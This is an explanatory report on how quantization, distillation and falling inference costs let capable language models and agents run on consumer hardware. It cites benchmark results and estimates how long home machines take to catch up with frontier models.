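Compressing the cache to 4 bits would shrink the 26 gigabytes that the earlier 27-billion-parameter example needed for 100,000 tokens to less than 7. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 4-bit cache lowered the scores of the two larger Qwen models by less than a point. But with the same method, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 63% to 6% because that model's keys contained extreme values. Another method lowered its average by less than 2 points.

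Rounding errors can also build up in the fixed-size running summary that some newer models keep in place of part of the cache. In *ReplaySSM* (2026), storing the summary at 4 bits changed scores by at most 0.3 points when models read about 130,000 tokens and gave short answers. But some models lost accuracy when they wrote answers of up to tens of thousands of tokens, and the loss grew with the length of the answer. Using 8 bits for the copy that the model updates removed most of the loss.

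Rounded weights don't seem to cause the same steady growth in error. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, with 4-bit weights and 4-bit intermediate values, matched the 16-bit version over outputs of about 14,500 tokens. Errors in its running summary stayed flat over 32,000 tokens, and it found every item in a retrieval test at 64,000 tokens. No test reached 128,000 tokens.

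Older models did worse with long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens. Compression to 8 bits lowered scores by less than a point on average, but losses at 4 bits grew with the length of the input and tended to be larger in languages other than English. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a retrieval test, while Qwen 2.5 72B lost nothing on the same test with the same 4-bit method. The risk depends heavily on the model, so a good result for one is weak evidence that another will do well.

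### Agents at 4 bits

Agents can often repair their mistakes, which can hide the damage from quantization. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer-service agents on τ²-bench. On its telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. When only successful runs with at most two failed calls were counted, the 4-bit version scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit version.

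The extra errors did not accelerate over the run. The 4-bit model's error rate was 1.3 to 2 times the 16-bit model's at every stage, and almost all its invalid calls named tools that the 16-bit model had also tried to use. The researchers' explanation is that rounding changes a choice only when two options are nearly tied, which fits the findings on hesitation words. Qwen-3.6-27B rarely made invalid calls at 16 bits and was just as reliable at 4 bits. An owner can therefore estimate the risk by checking how often the uncompressed model makes invalid calls, although a high rate doesn't always lead to damage.

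Other agent tests also found small losses in final scores at 4 bits. On a multi-turn test of tool use, Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B's score fell from 55.9% to 54.1% at 4 bits and to 47.3% at 3 bits. Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in four coding agents, but the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, dropped about 3 points from a score of only 14%. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 17 problems without running its code, but with AWQ at 4 bits it solved none that way. It made up for this by testing and revising more programs, which takes extra time on a slow machine.

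Agents also can't repair every mistake, because although an invalid tool call usually produces an error message, an overlooked requirement may produce no warning. *SteerDistill* (2026) examined turns at which compressed agents departed from a successful run, and found that retrying without guidance produced a correct action at only 9.6% of those turns. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on twenty tasks, and found that which version recovered better changed with the prompt and the scoring.

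These runs are much shorter than the agent tasks that use millions of tokens. The telecom runs had a median of about 16 agent turns, and the coding agents could make at most five tool calls per problem. Even a constant error rate would do more harm over thousands of turns, especially where an agent can't undo its actions. Better scaffolding can offset some of this harm. When Jang and colleagues had the 4-bit Gemma model diagnose each failed call and reminded it which tools it had, invalid calls fell to 2.9% and its score rose to 71.3%, higher than the 16-bit model's score without that help.

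## Small models trained on the reasoning of large ones

Distillation, unlike quantization, produces a different model with far fewer parameters. A large model, the teacher, writes solutions to many problems, and a developer trains a small model, the student, to write the same text. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and takes up 336 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A student with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card.

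To distill reasoning, a developer collects problems with known answers and has the teacher attempt each of them, often several times. A program compares the results with the known answers and discards the failures, a step called rejection sampling. The remaining solutions, with their long chains of thought, become the student's training text. At each point in a solution, the student gives every possible next token a probability, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the teacher's token becomes more likely. It does this by minimising

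loss = −(1 ÷ T) × sum of ln p(t)

where T is the number of tokens in the solution and p(t) is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token at position t. A token that the student considered 10% likely adds 2.3 to the sum before the division by T, and one it considered 90% likely adds only 0.1.

Training a small model (the student) on a large model's (the teacher's) solutions stores the results of the teacher's run-time computation in the student's weights. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem once in ten attempts, the developer needs ten attempts, on average, to get each correct solution. If training on these solutions raises the student's success rate from 5% to 50%, its owner needs four attempts instead of 45 for a better than 90% chance of at least one right answer.

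The student model still has to generate its own chain of thought for every new problem. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics competitions, and more than 18,000 on the hardest problems. At 50 tokens per second, a student that reasons at similar length needs about three minutes for an average problem. Distillation therefore helps a model fit on a home machine more than it reduces the number of tokens the machine must generate.

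### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1 and published all six. About 600,000 samples contained reasoning, and the rest covered writing and other general tasks, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The table gives percentage scores from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at PhD level.

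| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
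| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, scored 9.3% on AIME, less than a third of the smallest student's score. On GPQA, however, GPT-4o scored 49.9%, while that student scored 33.8%, not much better than guessing among four options.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science for more than 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% and 57.2%. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model sometimes finds, while a teacher can supply solutions it would almost never find.

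DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the student models after distillation, though it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. The company added that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation also requires someone to build a strong teacher model first.

### What s1 achieved with 1,000 examples

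Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) wanted to know how little training text a student model needs. They collected 59,029 questions and obtained a chain of thought and a solution for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They then removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 examples across 50 fields, favouring long chains of thought. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

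The researchers also controlled how long the model thought. Their software could end the thinking stage by inserting the marker that closes it, or extend it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

The original Qwen model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024. Training raised this to 50.0%, and the added "Wait" raised it to 56.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the last increase was from 15 correct answers to 17. The gains levelled off after the software had blocked the marker about six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

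Careful selection of examples mattered more than quantity. Sets of 1,000 chosen at random, only for length, or only for diversity lowered AIME scores by around 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 carefully selected solutions correct. The researchers had deliberately kept wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. Filtering out errors is therefore useful but not always essential.

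*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from this work that the ability to reason is already latent in the pre-trained weights. The speed of the training is consistent with that, but 1,000 examples did not bring out all of the ability. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800 times as many samples, scored 16 points higher on AIME. Its samples came from a different teacher, so quantity may not explain the whole difference. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's, the model's GPQA score rose from 59.6% to 63.6%, according to data from Epoch AI, slightly above the score of DeepSeek's student.

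### Training recipes and results in 2026

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes training that combines the two ways of learning. Alibaba trained the large Qwen3 models on examples of long reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, and finally on general tasks. The smaller models learned from the large ones through what Alibaba calls strong-to-weak distillation, both off-policy and on-policy.

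In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, as R1's students did. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text, and the teacher's probabilities for each next token show where it went wrong. The difference matters for long tasks because a student that has seen only the teacher's text has had little practice recovering from its own mistakes, and one bad step can lead it into situations its training never covered.

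Alibaba is less open about its newer models. The model card for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, lists pre-training and post-training but gives no recipe, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability comes from distillation. Alibaba's Qwen team uses the card to compare the model with its predecessor and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the highest effort setting.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
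|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 83.9 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line agents) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole code projects) | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 13.3 | 42.2 | Not given |

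The largest gains came on tasks where the model works as an agent. Its developers also report 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. The comparison is unfair because they corrected faulty tasks before running their own models, while the Opus figure is Anthropic's official score.

The model uses many reasoning tokens to achieve these results. It runs at its highest effort setting by default, and Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 reasoning tokens for demanding agent tasks. Generating that many would take about 33 minutes at best on an RTX 5090, which has a ceiling of 133 tokens per second. Qwen warns that lower effort can make an agent slower overall, because it analyses too little, fails more often and has to try again. Long contexts take relatively little memory, however, because only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a cache that grows with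 the text. By the earlier formula, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 6.6 gigabytes, a quarter of what the hypothetical 27-billion-parameter model needed.

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) called Qwen3.8-27B easily the most capable model a consumer machine could run at the time. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model from April 2026, was well behind. It scored 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 153, according to figures from an online discussion reproduced in Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か* (2026).

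On December 4, 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. TechNode reports that its training emphasised long knowledge work and coding tasks with visual results, such as websites, 3D models and games. Faisal (2026) notes in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that Alibaba did not publish the training data or the code.

The model has about 56 billion parameters, including 20.5 billion that the "35B" in its name leaves out. Those extra parameters are mostly in a lookup table with entries for short sequences of tokens, with some in a component that predicts several tokens ahead. At 4 bits per parameter, the full model takes up 28 gigabytes, which leaves little memory free on an RTX 5090. It uses fewer than 4 billion parameters per token, so it can generate text much faster than the dense Qwen3.8-27B.

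It also scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of the 12 tests Alibaba published. Artificial Analysis gave it 25 points on its Intelligence Index, five more than Qwen3.8-27B, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This independent result suggests that the improvement is not limited to tests Alibaba selected.

### Small models with many attempts

Distillation and repeated attempts reinforce each other. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5% on AIME with one attempt per problem, and 83.3% when the most common of its 64 answers to each problem was used. R1 itself, which is almost 100 times as large, scored 79.8% with one attempt.

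A gaming card can easily do this. At 4 bits, the student takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 could generate up to about 510 tokens per second. If each attempt takes 9,000 tokens and the KV cache is ignored, 64 attempts would take about 19 minutes one after another, and less time in parallel. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters per token, so the 64 attempts take roughly 12 times as much arithmetic as one R1 attempt of the same length, but the small model needs far less memory.

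Voting works well here because each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts often give different answers. GPT-4o rarely finds the right answer, so the same 64-way vote helped it much less, raising its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

With voting, the students with 7 to 70 billion parameters all scored between 80.0% and 86.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. R1 also scored 86.7% with voting. At least one of its 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so R1 with a perfect checker would have solved only one more.

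Majority voting is much harder to use on a report, a software design or a business plan, because no two attempts will be identical and two good ones may look quite different. Another model can judge the attempts, but DeepSeek found that model judges work best when comparing a short answer with a known correct one, and that the method carries over poorly to long or open-ended writing. For the same reason, a developer training a student on such tasks can't reliably remove the teacher's bad answers. The 200,000 general samples in R1's training set show that a student can still learn to imitate answers to these tasks, but its owner can't then improve them by generating 64 versions and choosing the most common one.

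A model's confidence in its own answers can partly replace a checker. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) trained small models to estimate how likely their answers were to be right. With 16 answers per question, weighting the votes by this estimate raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on mathematics questions from MathQA from 81.0% to 83.6%. The smallest R1 student scored almost eight points higher on school science questions when it stopped as soon as it was confident enough than when it chose the best of 16 answers. These gains are useful but much smaller than the 28 points that voting added on AIME, and both sets of questions still had definite answers.

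### Knowledge, reliability and minimum size

A student model can learn a method of reasoning from relatively few examples, but it has to store every fact separately. A 13.5-gigabyte model can't hold as many rare facts as a 1.4-terabyte one. R1's 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of its teacher on MATH-500 but fell 22 points short on GPQA, which requires much more scientific knowledge. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 partly because that test was nearly too easy to separate the models.

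Better training has since closed much of the gap on GPQA. Qwen3.8-27B scores 89.2%, compared with 71.5% for R1, with one twenty-fifth as many parameters. Its gap with a large model is still clearer on the broader questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where it scores 30.8% and Opus 4.6 scores 40.0%. An agent can make up for missing facts by searching the web if it knows what to look for. Qwen4's lookup table may also help, because it adds room for stored knowledge without the machine having to read all of it for every token.

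User reports suggest that small models do worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. One user of Qwen3.8-27B, in a post titled *Bench maxed*, accused Alibaba of tuning the model to the tests. In the forum discussion that Local Model Watch summarises, others said the model gets stuck in loops of "Hmm, no" and "wait!". They also said that it compares with Anthropic's small Haiku models at best, and that it is far behind the frontier in specialist engineering such as radio systems and chip design. The blogger whose article started the discussion disagreed. He found the model good enough for almost all his work and cut back on paid subscriptions. None of them published a controlled test, and some of the loops may come from heavy quantization. Still, the complaints fit Epoch AI's warning about small models and benchmarks.

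Long tasks are a clearer weakness. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult tasks for agents, Qwen3.8-27B earned an average score of 42.9 but fully passed only 20.4% of the tasks, because it often completes only part of a job. Partial work is useful to someone supervising the agent, but may not be to someone who leaves it running overnight. Its predecessor passed 10.6%, so reliability is improving quickly.

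Any minimum size for a capable general agent depends partly on what the model already knows. DeepSeek's early experiments seemed to point to a minimum, because reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement in a dense model with 7 billion parameters or a mixture of experts with 16 billion. Their answers grew longer but also more repetitive. The same kind of training later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model, which had received extra training in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version.

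The best small models have kept improving at general work, with no obvious limit so far, but doing many kinds of task well still seems to require a large model. Qwen4-35B-A3B has the highest Intelligence Index score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, so every open-weight model that beats it has at least 150 billion and is too big for a gaming graphics card. A student model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve competition mathematics, but the smallest student trained on R1's reasoning solved only 16.9% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. An agent that must plan, program, search and recover from errors needs more than one narrow skill.

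### How developers restrict distillation

Anyone who can collect enough of a closed model's output can use it to train another model. OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought, so customers see the final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. The major American developers also forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models.

In the s1 project, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 of Gemini's visible chains of thought solved 17 AIME problems, one fewer than Gemini. Google later replaced the full chains with summaries. Limiting the number of requests would probably not have prevented the project, because even its full pool of 59,000 questions is small for a commercial customer. Collecting 800,000 good samples, with several attempts at each problem, would be easier to notice.

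Indirect evidence suggests that hiding a model's reasoning delays other developers more than it stops them. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI released o1 with its reasoning hidden. It trained R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers in the required format, without examples of reasoning to imitate. Because the base model could have absorbed o1's text from the web, DeepSeek also experimented with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. That model improved too, which shows that reasoning can develop without training on another model's hidden reasoning.

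R1 then made the restriction less effective for everyone else. Anyone can run R1, read its full reasoning and train a student model on that reasoning, as Muennighoff and colleagues did for their improved model. As long as some strong reasoning models are open, hiding the traces of closed models protects only the difference in quality between the two.

People also try to imitate closed models directly. The model page *Qwen3.5 27B* offers a version of Alibaba's model that a third party trained on what it describes as reasoning chains from Claude Opus 4.6. According to the page, this version's thinking is more structured and has fewer redundant loops. If the chains are summaries or reconstructions, the model may learn Claude's style without much of its skill.

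Keeping the weights closed restricts outsiders further. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone with the weights can calculate them, but an ordinary API provides few or none. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba withheld the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship in November 2026, after releasing those of earlier flagships. DeepSeek said in December that it might stop publishing its most powerful models, though it gave safety as the reason.

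A developer can keep a large model closed and still openly release a small one distilled from it. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B only 18 days after the closed Qwen4-Max, with the same basic architecture and a licence that allows commercial use. If Alibaba distilled the small model from the large one, as its Qwen3 recipe suggests, then people can already run a model at home that has some of Qwen4-Max's skill.

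## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost of reaching a set level of performance at a given date. Smaller models, fewer bits per weight and shorter reasoning all reduce it. If it falls quickly, a job that needs a data center today may soon run on a home machine. Inference scaling would then delay the spread of frontier capability without preventing it.

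Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The estimate uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates, whether that was a cheap model that reasons for a long time or an expensive one that answers at once.

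*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. At a rate of 13-fold per year, the cost would have fallen only about 40-fold, so this example is far from typical. Its starting date is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's own list of models dates o3 to April 2025. The January date fits the smaller o3-mini.

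*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Luna's price as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens, even if reading the question costs nothing. Unless Epoch AI counted a discount, the newer model answered with almost no written reasoning. Needing so few tokens would help a home machine a great deal, but the saving may not all come from better models. Old test questions can leak into training data, and a model that has memorized an answer can give it without reasoning. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found patterns consistent with such leaks in six of nine benchmarks.

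Costs fell fastest in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold per year, and slowest on game-based puzzles, at 7- to 10-fold. The decline also slows as a capability ages. The cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when a model first reaches it, but at only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and that readers shouldn't treat the figures as exact.

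### Slower estimates

An earlier Epoch AI study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), estimated that the price of a given capability fell 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the task and the level of performance. It tracked the price per token, so it missed the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The analysis covers April 2024 to November 2025 and includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond (90% range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold per year on a practice version of the AIME mathematics exam (90% range 5.3 to 25.9). Epoch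 AI's figure of 13 is just above the first range and inside the second.

Zhu's estimate is much lower. List prices per token, adjusted for the capability of the models on sale, fell by about 40% per year from January 2025 to July 2026, and didn't fall in the last seven months of that period. This index covers the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest option. The index also doesn't count savings from using fewer tokens. The lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability, which Zhu tracked separately, fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold per year, depending on the level. The two studies use different tests and periods, but together they suggest that much of Epoch AI's 13-fold fall comes from using fewer tokens.

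### Whether the burden persists

Ord argued that inference scaling imposes a lasting cost because users have to pay for the computation again with every task. Epoch AI objected in a February 2026 reply that Ord's figures for agents cover only models that were the best available at their release, so they leave out how much cheaper the same ability becomes afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that the cost usually falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. At that rate, if an AI can first copy a complex web interface for $50,000, the same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

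Epoch AI's own example is at the slower end. The number of output tokens used on FrontierMath fell from 43 million to 5 million in eight months, as described earlier, but each GPT-5.2 token cost almost three times as much. The total cost therefore fell only about threefold, or roughly fivefold at a yearly rate. A higher price per token may mean a larger model, which a home machine might not have the memory to run.

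Ord's argument is stronger for frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Higher spending accompanied about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but much less of the progress in mathematics and software. Each new record may therefore cost more than the last. The 3- to 18-fold estimate is based on only five to seven models per benchmark, and reasoning models arrived during the period it covers, which may have caused a one-time jump in spending.

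### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated what caused the fall. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster among all models than among open-weight ones, that suggests profit margins are shrinking. They then divided the open-weight rate by the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% per year, and attributed the rest to better models and software. The factors in each column multiply to give the total.

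| Cause | Yearly factor, GPQA Diamond | Yearly factor, practice AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Smaller profit margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The figure in the first row is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it in its calculations but notes that it comes from two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period.

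Prices can fall a long way without any change in the computation, because providers can cut their margins. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that providers' prices for the same model often differed tenfold, and estimated that many closed models sold at a large mark-up. Lower margins don't help someone who already runs a model at home. Prices can also be too low to cover costs. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies use investors' money to subsidise their users, so part of the fall in prices may not come from better technology.

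Home users benefit from cheaper hardware only when they buy a new machine, and recent prices have risen. Memory bandwidth per dollar fell by about 36% between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio, because the price rose much more than the bandwidth did.

For running models at home, the most useful savings come from better models, whether through distillation, fewer active weights or shorter reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, mixtures of experts reached high scores most cheaply, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size and that coordinating them is inefficient at small scale.

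Only some improvements in serving software help a home machine. Speculative decoding and smaller KV caches do. Paged attention, which stores the cache in small blocks to waste less memory, mostly helps a server holding many users' caches. Large-scale batching, which cut the weights read per token about twelvefold in the earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro example, is possible only on a server with hundreds of users. Gundlach and colleagues don't separate gains from serving software from gains from better models, so their factor of about 3 is probably somewhat too high for a home machine that its owner doesn't replace.

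If the hardware and margin factors in the table also explain part of Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, removing them leaves a fall of about 4- to 8-fold per year.

### A simple model of the wait

Suppose that a frontier run uses R times as much computation as a home machine can supply in the time its owner is willing to wait. Suppose also that the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor d each year. After t years, the run needs R ÷ d^t times what the machine can supply. The machine catches up when this ratio reaches 1, so

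wait in years = ln R ÷ ln d

The table gives the wait in years, assuming that d stays constant, every saving reaches the home machine, the owner keeps the same machine, and someone publishes a suitable model that fits in its memory.

| R | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

An R of 1,000 is plausible for a large team of agents. The upper limit given earlier for a project like Axiom Math's, with 24 agents, was about 2.5 billion tokens. That is about 83 times the 30 million tokens that a home machine generates in a week at 50 tokens per second. If each token from the frontier model also takes 12 times as much computation, R is about 1,000. For a single frontier agent working for one week, R would be only 12, and the wait would be about a year at d = 13 or a year and a half at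 d = 5.

The wait grows with the logarithm of R, so even a very large difference in computation adds only a few years. Multiplying R by ten adds 0.9 years at d = 13 and 2.1 years at d = 3. The choice of d matters more. For R = 1,000, the wait is 2.7 years at Epoch AI's headline rate, but 3.3 to 5.3 years with the 4- to 8-fold range that excludes margins and new hardware.

The yearly fall in cost also slows with time. If it declines steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the wait for R = 1,000 is still 2.7 years, but the wait for R = 10 shortens from 11 months to 7, and the wait for R = 10,000 lengthens from 3.6 years to 4.2. Assuming a constant rate therefore overestimates the wait for small gaps and underestimates it for very large ones.

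Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. At d = 13, that lag corresponds to an R of at most 13. Such a value is reasonable for benchmark questions, which take far less computation than a project involving dozens of agents.

### When frontier budgets keep growing

If frontier budgets also grow by a factor g each year, a result that the frontier first reaches s years from now will have a longer wait:

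wait in years = (ln R + s × ln g) ÷ ln d

Each year of frontier progress adds ln g ÷ ln d years to the wait. With g = 3, the low end of the growth that Gundlach and colleagues found, the added wait is about 5 months at d = 13 and 8 months at d = 5. With g = 3, d = 13 and R = 1,000, a result first achieved today reaches the home machine in 2.7 years, and one first achieved three years from now reaches it 4.0 years after it is achieved.

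The home machine still improves in this case, gaining about 8 months of frontier progress per calendar year at g = 3 and d = 13. It falls further behind, but any capability already reached at the frontier eventually becomes possible at home.

With g = 18, the high end of the range, the wait at d = 13 grows by more than 13 months per year. The cost per run is very unlikely to keep growing that fast, because a $1 run would cost about $1.9 million after five years. These growth rates measure spending, and hardware is getting cheaper, so the computation per run may be growing even faster.

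A model may never complete some tasks, however long the owner waits for an answer. METR (2026) defines the cost at a fixed score as the smallest expenditure with which a model reaches that score, and notes that this cost is finite only if the model can reach the score. Epoch AI's reply raises the possibility that a model below a certain number of parameters cannot act as a strong general agent, no matter how well its developer distils it. In that case, the owner would have to buy more memory.

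### Wider access and a more distant frontier

Efficiency improvements also help the companies that run the data centers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which raises the level each can reach with the same resources. The paper is about training costs, but the distinction also applies to running models.

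Suppose a home machine can supply 1 unit of computation and a data center 1,000. If every task comes to need only a thirteenth as much computation, the home machine can do work that used to take 13 units, and the data center can do work that used to take 13,000. The home user gains many old capabilities, but the data center still has 1,000 times as much computation and can use it for new ones. Heim and Pilz conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs help large investors stay ahead even as more groups reproduce what those investors have already done.

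How much that advantage is worth depends on the returns to computation. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes research in which diminishing returns let models trained with modest resources approach the best ones over time. Scores converge this way only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically, or if the test has a maximum that both models approach. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, so a thousandfold advantage is always worth three times that number. A test with a maximum can hide a real difference, since the stronger model may be able to do harder work that the test doesn't include.

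Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem because frontier models are also rapidly getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good argument about competition between companies, since a customer may prefer a closed model that is both better and cheaper to run. The argument matters much less to someone who needs only one fixed capability and wants to run it privately. Once that capability fits on a home machine, they can keep running it there even if better models exist elsewhere.

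### Whether long agent tasks get cheaper as fast

Mathematics and science questions and games are much shorter than the tasks people give agents. A model can save nearly all its reasoning tokens on a multiple-choice question if it learns to recognise the answer. An agent that repairs software still has to read the code, run it and respond to the results. Epoch AI accepts in its reply to Ord that harder tasks often require more steps, which limits how far better reasoning can reduce the token count.

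The best direct test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from only 13 data points that the cost of a given score fell 4.7-fold per year, with a 90% range from a 32-fold fall to an increase of almost 50%. For R = 1,000, the home machine catches up in 4.5 years at the central estimate and 2 years at the fastest, but never if costs are rising.

Newer cheap models can also be weak in the abilities that matter most for agents. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, and beat it on 9 of 23 benchmarks. But on MRCR, a test of recalling details from long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. An agent with a history of several hundred thousand tokens needs this ability, because it may repeat work if it forgets an earlier result.

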